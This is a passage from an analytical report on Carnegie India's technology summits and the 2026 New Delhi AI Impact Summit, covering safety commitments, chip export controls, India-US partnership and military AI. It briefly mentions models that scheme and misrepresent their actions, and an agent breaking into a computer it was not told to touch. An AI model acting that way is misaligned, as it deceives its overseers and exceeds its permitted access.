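The cybersecurity panel, by contrast, preferred norms that do not mention AI. Its speakers acknowledged that AI gives attackers deepfakes, convincing phishing messages and malware that acts on its own, and lowers the skill that cyberterrorism requires, though it also helps defenders find intrusions faster. But a rule that states must not attack each other's hospitals applies whether or not the attacker uses AI, and it will not go out of date when the technology changes. The speakers accepted that voluntary norms are weaker than binding rules but thought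 they could set a standard for states.

Such norms fit attacks that a person or a government decides on. They fit less well when the AI system itself is the weak point, for example when someone tampers with a model's training data or an agent breaks into a computer nobody told it to touch. The summit's own cybersecurity recommendations include one rule specific to AI, that governments and companies should agree on standards for marking AI-generated content.

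### How much of it was about severe risk

Very little of the April 2025 programme dealt with the risk of severe harm from frontier models. None of the 27 titles on the public agenda mentions it. The cybersecurity panel came closest, and the panel on the promise of AI touched on who controls advanced systems. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of the group drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, was on Krishnan's panel, but Carnegie India's summary of that discussion covers impact, inclusion and government capacity. In December 2023, by contrast, Weaver and Sellitto had argued in public about whether anyone can estimate the risk of a frontier model.

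The two camps of April 2025 disagreed less than it seems. The obstacles Nilekani named, error and lost trust, are also reasons for governance, and Verdier meant governance to bring the benefits that Krishnan promised. Both camps were talking about reliability in ordinary use. A model can give a farmer good advice for years and still help someone else design a weapon, so its record with farmers is poor evidence of whether it would help with weapons.

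### Advice for India's own summit

On 10 April Carnegie India held a closed brainstorming session called "India's AI Summit: From Action to Impact". Participants wanted the coming summit to include the views of small firms, smaller Indian cities and the Global South, and to build on what companies had promised at earlier summits. They also asked for AI that serves farming, health and education, for new ways to finance it, and for fair access to technology under other countries' export controls. Carnegie India later published recommendations that added workforce training, sandboxes, climate-friendly AI and "an AI Safety Institute rooted in democratic values".

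Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, had already announced such an institute on 30 January 2025, describing a hub that would work with universities and other partners. The recommendation was therefore a request to carry out an existing promise, and it did not specify what the institute should do. Britain's institute had tested frontier models before their release, which takes money, expert staff and the cooperation of foreign companies. An institute that studies bias in Indian languages needs less of all three. India's guidelines of November 2025 recommended giving the institute the resources to advise on trust and safety, so its resources were evidently still an issue.

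Carnegie India held another Innovation Dialogue on 11 December 2025, this time in New Delhi and as an official pre-summit event for the AI summit. Its central question, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025), was how to ensure that AI creates "measurable impact for people". The speakers gave examples of AI in farming, health care and education, and discussed computing power, data quality and digital readiness. The discussion was close to Krishnan's April programme, and the event took the government's aim as its starting point.

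Rudra Chaudhuri said there that discussions in the United States and China often focus on superintelligence, while India looks at what AI does for farmers, patients and students today. His example was a service that gives 16 million farmers advice on crops in 19 or 20 languages, according to The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). That figure is the number of farmers reached, and measuring the service's impact would require comparing their harvests or incomes with those of similar farmers who did not get the advice.

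### What the AI Impact Summit delivered

The AI Impact Summit met in New Delhi in February 2026. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays by Carnegie India scholars, gives the fullest account of its results. The table compares those results with the recommendations of April 2025.

| Recommendation, April 2025 | Result, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Include the Global South | First summit of the series in a developing country; 92 countries endorsed its declaration |
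| Include small firms and regional voices | No specific measure among the main results |
| Use AI for health, farming and education | Global AI Impact Commons, a shared library of working examples |
| Train workers | Frameworks for teaching skills fairly |
| Finance AI and set up sandboxes | More than $200 billion in investment announcements; no sandboxes among the main results |
| Make AI climate-friendly | Voluntary principles on efficient AI |
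| Secure fair access to technology | Voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Continue earlier company commitments | New commitments from 13 companies, on other subjects |
| Set up an AI Safety Institute | No new step among the main results; a proposal for a shared store of testing tools |

Several rows match, but this is weak evidence that the April discussions influenced anything, because Krishnan's ministry helped to organise the AI summit and he had laid out much of the same agenda himself. The only documented link is between Carnegie India and one of the results, the Global AI Impact Commons. Singh and colleagues disclose in a footnote that Carnegie India contributed to the Commons and advised the working group on economic growth and social good as a "knowledge partner". This doesn't show that the idea came from the April 2025 summit. Their essay on the Commons therefore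 assesses a project that their own institution worked on, though they criticise the project and suggest adding cases in which AI failed.

The broad support for the declaration was a diplomatic success, since the United States and Britain had both refused to sign in Paris. But the signatories committed to little. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the governments "take note of" the charter and the Commons, both of them voluntary. The charter promotes access to computing power and other resources "while respecting national laws", which include American export controls. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. At the same summit, the United States strongly rejected any mechanism for governing AI globally, although such a mechanism was much of what Gill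 had asked for.

The week drew more money than Krishnan's advice had suggested. Fortune (2026) judged it "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Two Indian groups, Reliance and Adani, pledged a combined $210 billion over seven to ten years, mostly for data centres, whereas the April participants had wanted financing for small AI projects. The pledges also make the climate recommendation more urgent, because India's data centre capacity may grow from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 by 2030, and the ministry's efficiency guidelines for data centres carry no penalties.

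Continuity with the earlier company commitments was weakest on safety. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to set risk thresholds for their frontier models and test them before release. In New Delhi, 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Neither New Delhi promise builds on the Seoul thresholds. The testing promise has some value for safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil, but it allows "flexibility" in the choice of tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

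Bharadwaj counted references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley Park, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. A word count is a crude measure, and the New Delhi text does have a passage on "secure and trusted AI". The working group behind that passage proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing AI in the Global South. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, the declaration mentions a Trusted AI Commons, which appears to be the same idea. Of the results, it is the closest to the accessible safety tools that the April panel had requested.

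Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was still president of the Carnegie Endowment in April 2026, had attended all four AI summits. In Singh and Cuéllar's podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (2026), he defended the questions asked in New Delhi about crops, public services and jobs. He thought a safety agenda had to include these questions for the rest of the world to take part in it. But he thought people were still not taking the loss of control over AI seriously enough, and pointed to early evidence of models that scheme and misrepresent what they are doing.

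Bharadwaj suggests that governments use the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027, to discuss a shared institution that would independently audit AI models for the whole world. It would be modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and would serve both concerns. Developing countries could use test results that they cannot afford to produce themselves. But the institution would need access to the companies' most capable models, and nothing the companies signed in New Delhi obliges them to provide that access.

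## Who gets the technology and how it is used in war: both editions

The AI services that Indian officials promised in April 2025 have to run on chips designed by American companies and made mostly in Taiwan. Speakers at both summits disagreed about whom India should rely on for such technology and what conditions the seller may set. They also discussed what armed forces should be allowed to do with the technology.

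### Choosing partners

In the opening session of the December 2023 summit, S. Jaishankar objected to a world economy in which a few centres produce and everyone else consumes. "A globalised economy means dispersed production," he said, according to ThePrint. He thought India was still catching up in many fields because its economic reforms of the 1990s had not been about technology. He also said governments need to regulate technologies that have downsides, as they have done before through treaties and international regimes. Other countries restricted India's access to technology after its nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998, but since 2016 India has joined three of the four main groups that coordinate export controls.

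Jaishankar also defended India's ties with Russia, saying the relationship was close to 60 years old, had saved India many times and was not the handicap people took it for. He argued that it made geographical sense too, since a neighbour's neighbour is a natural friend. He presumably meant China as the neighbour, which might find it harder to win Russia's support against India if Russia had its own reasons to stay close to India.

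Participants in the closed forum of April 2025 were less sure. According to Carnegie India, they said India's relationship with Russia had not distanced Russia from China as India had intended, and was one of the things holding back technology cooperation with the United States. In August 2025 the Trump administration put an extra 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods, on top of the existing 25 per cent, because India bought Russian oil. It removed the extra tariff in February 2026, saying that India had committed to stop buying the oil. The ties may still be worth having, since much of India's military equipment is Russian.

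Jaishankar's April 2025 address was more of a survey of possible partners. He said technology was now central to the "Make America Great Again" programme, which it had not been in Donald Trump's first term. He described China's progress as less dramatic but just as important, and said Europe's position had weakened as its relations with the United States, Russia and China came under strain. He expected more growth from trade with Western economies than with countries to India's east. He wanted India to choose its technology partners carefully because the choice would have lasting consequences.

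He thought India's own strengths were talent and data, which might let it skip stages of development that other countries had gone through. But talented people can emigrate, and participants in a closed session the same day listed brain drain among India's problems. Data is also of little use for AI without the computing power to train models on it, so India still depends on American chips.

Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, said more bluntly that Chinese direct investment would remain limited and that India would prioritize trusted partnerships with developed economies. Since 2020 India has required government approval for investment from countries that share a land border with it, a rule aimed mainly at China.

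Such a rule keeps Chinese owners out of Indian companies but does not stop Indian companies from buying Chinese parts. Vikram Misri, the foreign secretary, acknowledged at the forum that trade with China was still growing despite the restrictions. The restrictions may even add to it, because a Chinese firm that cannot build a factory in India can export the product there instead. For this reason, India's Economic Survey, which the government's chief economic adviser oversees, argued in July 2024 for letting in more Chinese investment. The summit's closing panel also disagreed with Goyal, recommending a "reset" with China through cooperation in manufacturing, technology and green industry. Relations improved somewhat, and in August 2025 Narendra Modi visited China for the first time in seven years.

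Goyal said the national interest mattered more than speed in trade talks with the United States and Europe, and complained that Europe was bringing climate rules and other matters into trade deals. Waiting did India little harm with the EU, since the two sides had hoped to finish by the end of 2025 and did so in January 2026. India and the United States did not announce the framework of a deal until February 2026, and many Indian exporters faced American tariffs of 50 per cent for six months before that.

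### Who may buy advanced chips

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends listed goods to certain countries or customers. The government lists the goods by their technical features, and officials can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls. Its rules also cover many foreign-made goods if the manufacturer used American technology, so they apply to an Nvidia chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer in Asia.

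The main measure for AI chips is "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. In October 2023 the bureau began requiring a licence to send China any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The bureau's 2022 rule had also depended on how fast chips exchange data with each other, and Nvidia had got round it by selling China versions with slower connections and almost the same computing power.

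Thea Kendler, who ran these controls, gave a keynote at the December 2023 summit and then joined a panel with Vani Rao of India's foreign ministry and Peter Sandler of the European Commission. Explaining the policy to reporters in New Delhi that April, she had said that China's "military-civil fusion strategy" made it very hard for companies to know who would end up using their products, and that advanced chips could help model weapons or run surveillance that violates human rights, according to Lokmat Times' *China has military-civil fusion strategy* (2023). A month before the summit, she defended acting without allies, saying the United States "could not wait" for them to agree to similar rules, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023).

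Acting alone was quicker, but it meant that friendly countries had to live with rules they had not helped to write. Before the summit, Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India asked in *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls* (2023) how India could deal with export controls while joining partnerships meant to get it more technology.

The main partnership was the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). Joe Biden and Modi announced it in May 2022, according to the White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023). The two governments launched it in January 2023, according to the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *India and the United States Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024). Carnegie India's report on the April 2025 summit incorrectly gives the date as 2021.

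SPAN (2024), the US embassy's magazine, reported that Jonathan Finer, the American deputy national security advisor, called iCET "the engine that is propelling our partnership into the future" at the December 2023 summit. He said the two countries had broken down many of the barriers between them and would soon be able to work together on semiconductors, AI, quantum computing and space. One of his examples was NISAR, a joint radar satellite that was due for launch in early 2024 and launched in July 2025.

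Finer also had official business in New Delhi, and on the day of his speech he reviewed iCET with Misri, then India's deputy national security adviser. In his meetings he also acknowledged that India had set up an inquiry into "lethal plotting in the United States", according to the White House's *Readout of Principal Deputy National Security Advisor Jon Finer's Travel to India* (2023). American prosecutors had just accused an Indian official of directing a plot to kill a Sikh activist in New York. The technology talks went ahead anyway, which is better evidence of commitment than anything in the speech.

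In January 2025, a week before it left office, the same administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy American AI chips with few limits, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. India was in the large group in between, where the rule capped each country's total purchases at 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders didn't count towards the cap, and companies that met American security standards could apply to exceed it.

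Fifty thousand H100s need roughly 75 megawatts, at about 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling and networking. That was about 5 per cent of India's data centre capacity in 2025. The cap left plenty of room for the 15,000 GPUs in the government's AI Mission, but it would have been tight for the giant private data centres that Indian companies were planning.

Tarun Chhabra, the former National Security Council official, said at the April 2025 summit that the rule was meant mainly to stop China from getting computing power through third countries, not to hinder India. He said it also responded to worries about subsidised AI infrastructure in the Gulf. The list of countries is consistent with this, since Poland, Israel and Switzerland were in the same group as India. But an Indian company still needed special permission to get more than 50,000 chips, and Chhabra could no longer promise that Washington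 would change anything.

The day before, officials from both countries had discussed the rule with companies, lawyers and researchers in the closed Track 1.5 dialogue on AI infrastructure. According to Carnegie India's summary, participants said the rule constrained the building of AI infrastructure in India. They made a moderate request, asking the United States to rationalise the caps and simplify the procedures while keeping the rule's core security aims.

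More chips alone would not have been enough, and the dialogue also called for reliable renewable power, a better grid and trusted suppliers of energy equipment. AI data centres run day and night, which is hard to manage on solar power alone. In a separate closed session, participants thought small nuclear reactors would be critical for India's AI plans. They saw an obstacle in India's 2010 liability law, under which a plant's operator could recover the cost of an accident from its suppliers. Jaishankar said at the summit that the law had to change. In December 2025 parliament replaced it and opened the nuclear industry to private companies, though new reactors will still take years to build.

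The dialogue's third proposal, to jointly promote American open-weight models, was partly a response to DeepSeek. Participants thought this would spread AI in India and keep the United States in the lead. Chhabra also recommended such models, naming Meta's Llama as an alternative for buyers worried about security, and said there were no plans to put export controls on them. But within a year Chinese companies were making the strongest open-weight models, so an Indian start-up that followed this advice might have had to accept a weaker one.

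The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was scrapping the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It promised a replacement and meanwhile issued guidance on how to spot buyers who might pass chips on to China, in which it also warned companies against using advanced chips from the Chinese company Huawei. As before the rule, India could generally buy American AI chips without a licence.

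The Track 1.5 participants therefore got more than they had asked for, but probably not because of anything said in New Delhi. The administration had its own reasons, as it showed the same week by announcing large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the kind that had worried the rule's designers. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. In December he said Nvidia could sell the H200, which is more advanced than the H100, to approved customers in China.

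Carnegie India's *India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group* dates TRUST, the successor to iCET, to Modi's visit to Washington in February 2025. Modi and Trump promised a roadmap for American AI infrastructure in India by the end of that year, and the Track 1.5 dialogue took its title from the roadmap. Speakers on the summit's TRUST panel wanted cooperation on AI to go both ways and hoped for more projects like the plant that the American company Micron is building in Gujarat. The plant only partly fits Jaishankar's idea of dispersed production, because it packages and tests memory chips that Micron makes elsewhere.

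There is less public record of TRUST than of iCET, which held two high-level meetings and produced long joint fact sheets. Much of the public cooperation in early 2026 took place under other names. At the AI Impact Summit in February, the American ambassador, a State Department under secretary and Micron's chief executive took part in a session on American AI exports, according to Digital Watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports Powering the Future* (2026). India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. These arrangements are more favorable to India than the Diffusion Rule, but a later administration could still bring back the caps.

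### AI in war

Kendler argued against selling chips to China partly because of their possible military uses. The December 2023 summit also had a keynote and a panel on military AI. Carnegie India noted in its agenda that debate about AI's harms had focused mostly on misinformation and jobs, while governments in the Global North were becoming more worried about generative AI in war.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, gave the keynote. Her office headlined its notice of the speech with the line "We are at a crossroads with technological developments" (2023). She developed her argument in the podcast *Izumi Nakamitsu on Exploring the Geopolitics of Technology* (Bhandari and Nakamitsu, 2023) with Bhandari, who had moderated the panel. They discuss the claim that evidence-based rules would let armed forces adopt AI faster, and that a lack of rules could lead to bad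 outcomes that hold the industry back.

The reasoning is plausible. Commanders are unlikely to rely on a system that identifies targets if nobody knows how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and many countries have military lawyers review new weapons before use. An agreed way of testing such systems would help both groups. But the evidence is hard to get, since armies keep their test results secret and battle conditions differ from test conditions. The reasoning is also an odd argument for disarmament, because people who think machines should never choose human targets do not want faster adoption.

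The podcast also compared the task with nuclear disarmament. Both require many governments with different interests to agree, but AI is harder to inspect because it is software that anyone can copy, while uranium is a rare material that inspectors can weigh. Private companies also develop most of the technology, so the podcast recommended involving them in writing the rules.

Eric Desautels, of the State Department's arms control bureau, represented the United States on the panel. His government preferred voluntary rules and had drawn up a declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, a set of guidelines with no legal force. India was not among the 32 states that had endorsed it by 1 November 2023 (Lieber Institute, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023) or the 47 that had done so later that month (Vergun, *U.S.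 endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023).

India's representative on the panel was Anupam Ray, its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He set out his government's position there in two speeches the following year. In June 2024, in the *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the CD Plenary meeting* (2024), he asked governments not to stigmatise technologies that have both civilian and military uses. India feared that rules meant for weapons would restrict technology that poor countries need for development. The chip controls give that fear some basis, because they are a security measure that also affects hospitals and universities. Ray added that the effects of a technology become clear only once people use it widely. That is a reason to wait before making rules, but by then armies may already depend on the technology.

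In August he turned to autonomous weapons, roughly those that select and attack targets without further human action. In the *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts* (2024), he said India could support a "politically binding instrument". A government that broke such an agreement would face criticism but would not break a treaty. He wanted countries to agree first on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and to keep the talks within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus.

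Definitions matter because a broad one would cover the guns that warships have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, while a narrow one might leave out a drone whose operator has two seconds to object. But if countries must first agree on a definition, any country that dislikes the likely rules can delay them by disputing the definition. Ray also said AI could help armies obey the laws of war. It could if it made attacks more accurate, but an army could also use that accuracy to attack more often.

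India wanted its armed forces to adopt AI, though its diplomats were cautious about rules. In his video message to the December 2023 summit, the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, invited private companies to invest in defence research, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Technology Summit 2023* (2023). The DeepSeek panel of April 2025 went further and called for closer work between civilian developers and the armed forces. Its speakers included Raj Shukla, a retired lieutenant general who had also been on the military AI panel in 2023. Carnegie India's report then recommended "civil-military fusion" to break down the barriers between the two sectors in an AI arms race.

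Kendler had used almost the same phrase to explain why China could not have advanced chips. Washington would treat India differently because India is a partner and China is a rival. But if Indian start-ups and the Indian army share computers and models, an American exporter will find it harder to tell who is using its chips. The Track 1.5 participants had accepted that such security concerns were legitimate, but the published recommendations don't deal with this conflict.

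Countries have tried to agree on military AI in several forums at once. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a voluntary "Blueprint for Action". About 60 countries endorsed it, but India did not. *AI in Warfare the REAIM Summit and India's Approach*, published by CENJOWS, a think tank linked to India's armed forces, calls this a "wait and watch" approach. Carnegie India's *Charting the Global Dialogue on Military AI* (2024) reports that participants in a closed discussion earlier in 2024 saw only a narrow window for regulating military AI, which makes waiting look riskier. The United States changed its position, declining to sign the declaration at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026.

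India has since become more active, mostly at the UN. Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that India was committed to responsible military AI and had a national framework for judging whether defence systems are trustworthy, according to News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India's commitment to responsible use* (2026). In June India co-sponsored talks in Geneva that the UN's disarmament office convened with the Netherlands and South Korea. NDTV reported that India's ambassador there, Charanjeet Singh, said responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines". His statement addresses who is to blame after an attack, but not how much a human must do before it.

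When Ray addressed the expert group on autonomous weapons in August 2024, he mentioned the "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair had already circulated. Governments have long disagreed about the legal force of any such text. Many want a treaty, while the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Ray said India could support a politically binding text, which would fall short of a treaty but may be easier to agree on in a forum that decides by consensus.
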